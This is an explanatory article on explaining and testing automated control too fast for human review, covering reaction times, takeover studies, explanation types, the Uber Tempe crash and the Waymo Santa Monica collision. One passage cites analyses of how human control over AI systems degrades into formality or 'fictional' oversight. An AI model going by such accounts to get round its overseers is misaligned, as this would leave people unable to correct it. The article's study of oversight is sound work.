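# Explaining and testing automated control in cars and medical devices that act too fast for human review

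## Control loops, human reaction time and kinds of explanation

Automated control means that a machine measures a physical process and adjusts it without waiting for a person, as thermostats and aircraft autopilots do. Newer machines drive cars through city traffic, shock a failing heart from inside the chest, dose insulin overnight or hold a surgical patient at a steady depth of anaesthesia. Some have to act before anyone could check the action. People who build, license or are injured by such a machine still want to know why it acted as it did, and research on that question is called explainability. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the machine may run, and the evidence for that decision comes mostly from testing.

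### From sensor to action

A control loop is a cycle in which a machine repeatedly senses, decides and acts. Many times a second, a car's emergency braking system measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, works out whether a collision is coming, and brakes if so. An insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor runs the same cycle every few minutes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the driving version as a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Perception turns raw camera, radar and laser signals into a map of the car's surroundings, and actuation moves the steering, throttle and brakes.

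The policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns what the machine senses into what it does. Some policies are short enough to state in a sentence, such as "brake fully when a collision is less than a second away" or "stop the insulin when glucose is low and falling." Others are neural networks, in which training sets the values of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the rule is by reading them.

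An end-to-end network is one neural network, or one chain that engineers train as a whole, that turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path, such as camera images into a steering angle. A medical counterpart would turn the raw trace of a glucose sensor into a dose, with no separate step for estimating how much the patient had eaten. Most automated cars so far have a modular design, with separate programs for tasks such as perception and planning. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces between modules let engineers check or replace one program without re-examining the rest, and that an all-AI design without those checkpoints worsens existing worries about safety and explanation. But in newer designs prediction and planning feed back into each other, so every interface can pass its check even when the loop as a whole goes wrong.

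Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A simulated car might gain points for progress and lose a great many for a collision, and over many attempts the training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned more. Engineers can train a dosing controller on simulated patients in the same way, with a point for every interval in which glucose stays in the healthy range. They write the reward, but it sometimes produces behaviour they did not foresee. The truthful answer to "why did the car brake there?" may be that braking in similar situations earned more reward during training, which does not explain how the policy represented the situation. Reinforcement learning and end-to-end design are independent. An end-to-end network can learn by imitating human drivers, and reinforcement learning can tune a policy with only a few adjustable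 numbers.

### The test for human review

Suppose a person is supposed to check an act before it takes effect. That person must notice that something is happening, receive and understand an explanation, decide whether to agree, and then do something about it. Human review is possible only if

t(notice) + t(explanation) + t(decision) + t(action) < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the first sign of danger to the moment after which no action can prevent the injury. That moment comes before the injury itself, often well before. A car that can no longer stop in time is still some metres from the person it will hit.

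Nuclear engineers have worked with a version of this test for decades. *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concerns how much time operators need for safety actions and whether a plant must perform some of them automatically, an issue that dates from 1978. An American standard on manual actions in nuclear plants, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec summarises, sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may carry out a safety action or an automatic system must. For manual actions during fires, the NRC's guidance requests timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the action as far as possible, so a designer's guess about their speed is not enough.

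The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US handbook for road-safety engineers, divides a driver's response into detection, identification, decision and the start of the action. Most measured totals for the four stages fall between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and American road designers use 2.5 seconds to cover most drivers. At 55 miles an hour, a car travels about 25 metres per second.

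Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, quote more specific figures from the older literature: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a danger the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for something unexpected but common, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. They dispute the idea behind such figures. In recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the urgency of the situation passed a threshold, and sooner when it was more urgent. They measured urgency by looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view relative to its apparent size. On this account, a driver who brakes two seconds after a distant brake light comes on has not reacted slowly, because there was little to react to for most of that time. Part of the disagreement is therefore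 about when to start timing. The review test starts at the first sign of danger, as the older studies did, but the finding about urgency suggests that 1.5 seconds may be too pessimistic when the danger appears suddenly and close by.

How much the difference matters depends on the physics of braking, for which one formula is enough:

(impact speed)² = (initial speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

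A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and a constant braking force removes that energy in proportion to the distance travelled. The car therefore loses less than a third of its speed in the first half of the stopping distance and the rest in the second half, much of it in the last few metres. These proportions don't depend on the car's mass.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Assuming hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 6.2 metres in 0.45 seconds, which is the time to harm if only braking can prevent a collision. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, estimates that in an emergency the brakes engage about 0.3 seconds after a foot touches the pedal. *REACT* (2025) describes an experimental collision-avoidance system with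 an average response latency of 35 to 50 milliseconds. The table allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes in every row, including the computer's.

| Who or what responds | Response time | Distance covered before the brakes bite | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.05 s | 4.9 m | stops 1.4 m short |
| Driver who expects the danger | 0.75 s | 14.6 m | 39 km/h |
| Driver who responds in one second | 1.0 s | 18.1 m | 46 km/h |
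| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | 25 m, past the pedestrian | 50 km/h |

The choice of human reaction time affects how hard the car hits, but none of those in the table is short enough to avoid the collision. The calculation also overestimates drivers' braking, because it assumes they reach full force at once, while Markkula and colleagues found that people build up their braking over time. None of these reaction times includes time to read an explanation. Adults read roughly four words a second, so even "braking for pedestrian ahead" would take about a second to read, more than twice the time available.

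### Taking over from automation

Many automated cars rely on a slower kind of human intervention, in which the system asks the driver to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds and a mean of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though that figure comes from only a few studies. People were one second faster the second time they faced a takeover. This makes it harder to plan for real emergencies, because most drivers will face their first one without practice.

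Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, also reports data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The distribution has a long right tail because some drivers are much slower than average, so a system that allows just enough time for the average driver gives many others too little.

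For that reason, Liang and colleagues separate the takeover time from the time budget, which is the time between the car's request and the point where the car reaches the limit of its abilities. Researchers have often tested a budget of seven seconds, and some concluded that it was too short for a distracted driver to grasp the situation. Using the budgets recommended in a range of studies, Liang and colleagues calculated an average margin of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of about 2.65 seconds. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

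Drivers who take over quickly may also control the car less well. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping, according to a summary from NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. Recordings from ordinary roads show behaviour that simulator studies do not capture. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. These systems steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and stays responsible. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 of the takeovers closely. Where the driver braked or steered, they began to do so before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, so these drivers had seen the trouble for themselves.

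Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 events where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at handover. In 78.5 per cent of them, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before, so the danger was typically still growing when the driver formally regained control. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off.

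### When speed is not the obstacle

Other machines leave enough time for human review, but usually no one who could do it is present. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a lethal rhythm. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart pumps almost no blood, the patient passes out within seconds, and the chance of survival falls with each minute. A cardiologist at the bedside could read the trace and approve a shock well within the first minute, but there is usually no cardiologist there, and the patient is unconscious.

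The insulin pump is slower still. Glucose shifts over tens of minutes and a dose keeps working for hours, so a user who is awake could read the reason for a dose and cancel it if they disagreed. A sleeping user cannot do this unless an alarm wakes them. Even a user who is awake will not weigh every decision, because a pump that revises its dose every five minutes makes 288 a day. An autonomous vehicle also often processes more data than a person could follow continuously and accurately, as Omeiza and Kunze observe in *Explainability*, guidance for engineers of such vehicles.

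People also cannot review an automated decision when they are unconscious or not paying attention. A patient under anaesthesia cannot review the dose that keeps them unconscious, though an anaesthetist in the room can. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the backup driver in an Uber test car was looking away from the road shortly before the car killed a pedestrian.

Recent writing on human oversight treats time as one of several conditions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI systems could fail, approval becomes a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to affect the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's ability to act, which includes skill, permission and a correct understanding of the situation, from whether an intervention is feasible at that moment,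 which depends partly on how often it is needed and how urgent it is. The pump's user may have all the necessary ability and still face 288 interventions a day. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep only the appearance of control, and proposes checking afterwards whether reviewers were ever able to alter an outcome. The car needs no such check, because 0.45 seconds is too little time for a reviewer to alter the outcome.

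People can still exercise judgement before the machine runs, by setting limits and examining the policy, and afterwards, by examining what it did. They need a different kind of explanation at each stage.

### Before, during and after the act

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of some target group understand a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. It defines the timing of an explanation by comparing the time of the explanation, t(E), with the time of the thing it explains, t(X). The explanation comes before when t(E) < t(X), during when t(E) = t(X), and after, or post hoc, when t(E) > t(X).

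When a machine acts fast, an explanation given during the act works in practice as a post-hoc explanation. If a message lights up at the instant a car brakes, the passenger understands it only after the braking is over. Explanations during the act suit longer acts, such as waiting at a junction or holding back insulin for an hour. Explanations given during an act do affect people. In an experiment in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), participants watched driving videos in which an explanation appeared as the car acted, giving both the action ("braking") and the reason (a merging vehicle). *When2Talk* (2026), on when an in-car assistant should speak, cites earlier findings that reasons improve understanding and trust more than a bare description of the action, and that timing affects how people judge an explanation.

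People can review an automated action before it happens if the system can predict the action and explain it in advance. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a system for ships that simulates its own ship and the surrounding vessels five seconds ahead, reruns its route planner, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the set course or the forecast becomes unreliable. The human supervisor then gets the explanation before the turn begins. A car can't make this kind of forecast when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

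Explanations can also be given well in advance, during an inspection. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why it cannot drive to a certain point. The software tests the instruction without moving the rover, finds the rule that blocks it, and reports that the point is too close to a waste drum. This works because an explicit logical program makes the rover's main decisions, while neural networks are confined to narrower jobs such as recognising objects. Engineers could run the same test on an end-to-end network in a simulator, but they would learn only that it avoided that drum, not whether it would avoid the next one. Luckcuck and colleagues add that a shorter explanation may be better in an emergency, since the operator could use the reading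 time to avert the danger.

### One decision or the whole behaviour, true or merely convincing

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why an insulin pump cut the dose at 3:10, while a global explanation covers general behaviour, such as how the pump responds whenever glucose falls. If the pump follows a written rule, the two are linked, because anyone can apply the rule to the recorded readings and reproduce the decision. A learned policy lacks this link, so even a hundred local explanations may not add up to a global one. Only a global explanation is of much use to someone deciding whether the device should run at all.

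Whether an explanation is faithful matters more than its timing or scope. A faithful explanation names what caused the decision, while a plausible one only sounds right. For example, a car might slow near a crossing and display "slowing for pedestrian" when its network was responding to the brake lights of the car in front. The message is plausible but false, and the car may not slow for the next pedestrian if no car is braking ahead. One way to test an explanation is to change the input, in this case by removing the pedestrian from the image, and see whether the car still slows.

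Omeiza and Kunze report that quantitative tests of this sort usually assess faithfulness, whereas research on autonomous driving has mostly relied on user studies, which assess whether people find an explanation clear, believable or reassuring. An explanation can do very well in a user study and still be wrong about the car. In the video experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, which is a sensible way to study human reactions but cannot show whether any real controller's explanations are true.

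Leue and colleagues want to close this gap by redefining explanation. Their revised definition admits only "provably correct" information that measurably helps the recipient, where "correct" means that it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They concede that models of the surroundings are always idealised. When the system is a large neural network, the system itself is harder to model, because nobody has a compact description of such a network from which to deduce the reasons for its outputs. Taken strictly, the definition would disqualify most of what learned driving systems now offer as explanations, so it seems fair as a warning but not very practical as a rule.

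How much faithfulness matters depends on who is asking. Omeiza and Kunze distinguish end users, developers and technicians, and a third group of regulators, auditors, investigators and insurers. A passenger or patient mostly wants a general idea beforehand of what the device will not handle, and a short explanation when it does something surprising. In a user study by Omeiza and colleagues, only the people who heard why the car did one thing and not another made more positive comments about trust afterwards. Increasing trust this way is a hazard if the explanations are unfaithful. An engineer can work with unpolished explanations, including heatmaps and raw logs, but a plausible false one will lead them to repair the wrong part.

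Before approval, regulators need a general explanation of how the system behaves, along with evidence that it holds in conditions the designer did not pick. After an accident, investigators need an explanation of a single decision, which must above all be faithful. They depend on records, and a UK Law Commission consultation paper, which Omeiza and Kunze quote, passes on a recommendation that automated vehicles store key data from before, during and after an accident. Victims or their families want the investigator's explanation in ordinary language and want to know who will be held responsible, but they are the least likely to hold any of the data.

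## The Uber test car in Tempe and its human backup

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, designed to do all the driving on routes mapped in advance. The system was still in development, so an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary.

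The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Uber supplied recordings from the car's sensors, software and cabin camera. They cover 5.6 seconds in which the car detected Herzberg continuously but never braked for her.

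### How the software lost track of her

The software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then assigned the object a goal, a guess at where objects of that class usually head, and used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and started the prediction again.

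| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
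| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, and her successive positions would have shown this if the software had kept them. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would move along the road, because vehicles and bicycles travel that way. It could have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing elsewhere.

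At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

### The suppressed second

Uber's software then held back braking for one second, which the company called action suppression. It did this whenever avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the system checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. The system gave no alert when action suppression began.

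Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The concern was reasonable, since in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute those to needless braking. Under a second rule, if the danger remained after the pause and braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

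The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its speed had dropped by a few miles an hour since the emergency began because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

The braking formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the pause raised the impact speed. This example assumes a car travelling at a constant 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) that can brake at 7 metres per second squared with no delay. If it starts braking 1.2 seconds from the pedestrian, it has 23 metres to slow down and hits her at about 15 mph. If it starts 0.2 seconds away, it has less than 4 metres and hits her at about 40 mph, with roughly seven times the energy. Allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage raises the 15 mph figure to about 25 mph.

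Removing the pause alone would not have achieved this. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than it had. With that limit and no pause, the same illustration gives an impact at about 34 mph.

The collision was also "unavoidable" only under the braking limit Uber had set for the software. Stopping within those 23 metres required braking at about 8 metres per second squared. Uber allowed 7, but police tests found that the car could manage about 9 on that road. If the brakes had acted instantly, the car could just have stopped in time. With a 0.3-second delay, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph.

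The Volvo already had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, both companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 cases the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber's experimental system was therefore worse in an emergency than the ordinary safety feature it replaced.

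### What the operator could have done

Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before impact. A surprised driver needs around 1.5 seconds to start braking, so she had almost no chance of stopping the car in time. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Even an alert at the start of action suppression would have left her only 1.2 seconds, and she had taken three seconds to assume control about 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was disengaging. That pause could help only an operator who had already seen the danger and begun to respond.

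She did have time earlier. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat after the first detection. Because drivers on a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane, it counted the available time from when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

That estimate looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. Calculating from distance instead gives about 2.7 seconds to respond. But an attentive operator would also have had to realise that the car was not going to brake by itself. The dashboard tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so it would not have shown her that the software had mistaken a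 pedestrian for a vehicle.

Vasquez was inattentive, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five.

The NTSB calls such behaviour a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in monitoring when a machine seldom fails. It cites research which found that people detect failures less well when failures are rarer, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice a failure. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but these rules also depended on operators staying vigilant.

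Uber had also weakened its supervision of the operators. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars, and gave the remaining operator the second person's job of recording unusual events on the tablet. Cabin cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, which gave Uber good evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest.

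### Blame and the nearest human

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

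Marc Green, a human-factors expert, calls this ranking inexplicable in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the NTSB correctly described the loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many routine trips, but then blamed the person who lost it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names the wider pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone," a human with limited control absorbs the blame for a machine's failure.

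The objection is strongest for the last second, when Vasquez could do almost nothing and the software was suppressing braking. It is weaker for the preceding minutes, when she could have watched the road but, according to the NTSB, chose to watch a television programme instead. But a lapse that a company can predict from research and its own disciplinary records is a design problem as well as a personal failing. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place."

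The NTSB does not assign legal fault. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. Safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer and the designers of the car and road, according to Streetsblog USA (2020). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

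At that hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. That description had fit the job better before Uber removed the second crew member. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Streaming records prove that the programme was playing, and the camera shows her looking down, but the phone was out of its view, so the recordings do not fully settle whether she was reading messages. The tablet's log contradicts her first statement to investigators that she had been using the tablet.

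### What the logs could explain

The account of the car's behaviour also changed during the investigation. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, and said the system was not designed to alert the operator. Fortune (2018) reported that the automatic braking system "was disabled." This was true of Volvo's system. According to the final report, Uber's own software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it first paused for a second and then did not brake hard because hard braking would not prevent the collision. It also sounded an alert, but far too late.

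The first version is plausible and close to the truth, but an engineer relying on it would have looked for a switch that someone had turned off. The final version identifies the thresholds and rules that kept the car from braking, each of which can be criticised and changed separately. Investigators could trace the error from stage to stage because the system was modular and recorded the class, the predicted path and the planned action separately. An end-to-end network might have left no such intermediate record.

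Even these logs do not fully explain the error, because they record that the software classed Herzberg as a vehicle but not what in the sensor data led it to do so. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian. In one passage it attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk, while in another it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross where there was no crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* followed the first passage and reported that the car could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks.

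Separate rules also made it easier to test a repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. It then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. The company reported that the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on the crash that had prompted the repairs. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear from this result which changes mattered most.

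Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had removed action suppression, allowed the cars to brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera triggered a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Commercial robotaxis have since stopped using backup drivers. A Waymo recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 of these vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

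## The Waymo collision in Santa Monica and the model of an attentive driver

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car, a Jaguar I-Pace, belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It had no passengers and, unlike the Uber car in Tempe, no backup driver. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

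The most detailed official account so far is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary published in March. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front-right headlight. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

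### What Waymo says and what the regulators recorded

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit."

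The NTSB's summary confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed. The mandatory crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces, lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too. The 6 mph figure is plausible given the girl's injuries, but so far Waymo is its only source.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), gives no speeds and does not mention the human comparison. It records that the collision happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which has video from the school and the car, instead describes a queue at a stop sign.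 Police said the child crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

PE26001 is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Waymo has replied to a twelve-part request for information, but the public record shows no NHTSA decision to close or escalate the case. The NTSB has not published a probable cause. A newer NHTSA inquiry, which Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November, concerns a different problem.

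### How the model driver reacts

The 14 mph figure comes from a mathematical model of how an attentive human would have reacted in the same traffic conflict. Waymo calls its version NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict." The modeled driver is sober and awake and never looks away from the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that no such person exists. The model is therefore a more demanding standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

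A simulation begins by giving the model driver the same position and speed as Waymo's car. The driver also has an expectation about what will happen next, for example that the lane ahead will stay clear. Each new observation is more or less surprising in light of that expectation. One standard measure of surprise is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the observation, given what the driver expects)

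An observation the driver thought 90 per cent likely carries about 0.15 bits of surprise, while one given a 1 per cent chance, such as a child's head appearing beyond the bonnet of a stopped car, carries 6.6 bits. Surprising observations shift the driver's belief from "the lane is clear" towards "someone is running into it", and the driver acts once that belief crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the driver often brakes unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the driver brakes too late. The model predicts faster reactions to sudden dangers than to gradual ones because sudden dangers provide strong evidence quickly. This is in line with the finding by Markkula and colleagues that drivers brake sooner in more urgent situations.

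Waymo's working version is simpler. Analysts study the scenario and mark two moments by hand, following written guidelines: when the first surprising evidence appears, and when that evidence has fully built up. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and a straight line fitted to human data converts it into a response:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The response time is measured from the first surprising evidence, and *a* and *b* are the fitted numbers. In Santa Monica, the first moment might be when part of the girl became visible past the Suburban, and the second when she was clearly running into the lane. These moments would be very close together, so the model would predict a quick response.

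*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the braking model. Once the driver responds, deceleration increases at 30 metres per second cubed until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes just under 0.3 seconds. The simulation runs braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and excludes any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object. The best remaining outcome becomes the benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) points out that this favours the model driver, since a real person has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

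The model's numbers come from recordings of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving. Waymo based the response times on drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict began. The original worked example was a rear-end conflict, and Waymo later used more recordings to cover other kinds of conflict. The model produces a single response time for each scenario, although response times vary among attentive drivers.

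### Testing against fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model driver and Waymo's software on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran a taxi service. They requested records of all 107 fatal collisions there between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing what the reconstructions were for. Excluding some crashes, such as those on roads where Waymo's cars could not drive, left 72.

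The researchers then replaced one of the original road users with a simulated Waymo car. In 39 simulations, it replaced the road user who had to respond to another's surprising action. Three of these were rear-end collisions that the car in front could not have prevented. In 20 others, the Waymo car avoided the crash through ordinary driving, for example by slowing early for a vehicle that might turn across its path. The model driver could be compared with the software only in the remaining 16 conflicts, which required emergency braking or steering.

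| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in estimated serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's 2022 software avoided only two more collisions than the model driver, both at intersections. In the seven conflicts involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, the software and the model driver each avoided every collision. The study therefore supports the claim that the software reacted earlier than the model driver in some intersection crashes, but it includes no case in which the model driver hit a pedestrian and the software did not. It also cannot show that the model driver reacts as attentive people would have in Chandler, because nobody could rerun those crashes with attentive people.

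Waymo also uses the model before its cars carry passengers without a human driver. In the testing programme that Kusano and colleagues describe, a new software version must do at least as well as the model driver across groups of similar conflicts, though not in every conflict. The scenarios come from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and expert judgement. Most tests run in simulation, often with sensor data recorded on a test track, so that the company can assess a version within weeks. The programme does not cover sensor failures. It also does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so its results are not a crash rate. Waymo uses other methods to assess sensor failures and crash rates.

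### Three tenths of a second

A rough calculation shows how much earlier the car must have braked than the model driver to produce the difference in impact speed that Waymo reports. Suppose both approach at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) and brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared. By the braking formula used for Tempe, slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The car must then have begun braking 2.3 metres earlier, a distance it covers in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If both instead follow the model driver's braking curve, the car must have begun braking about 0.25 seconds earlier.

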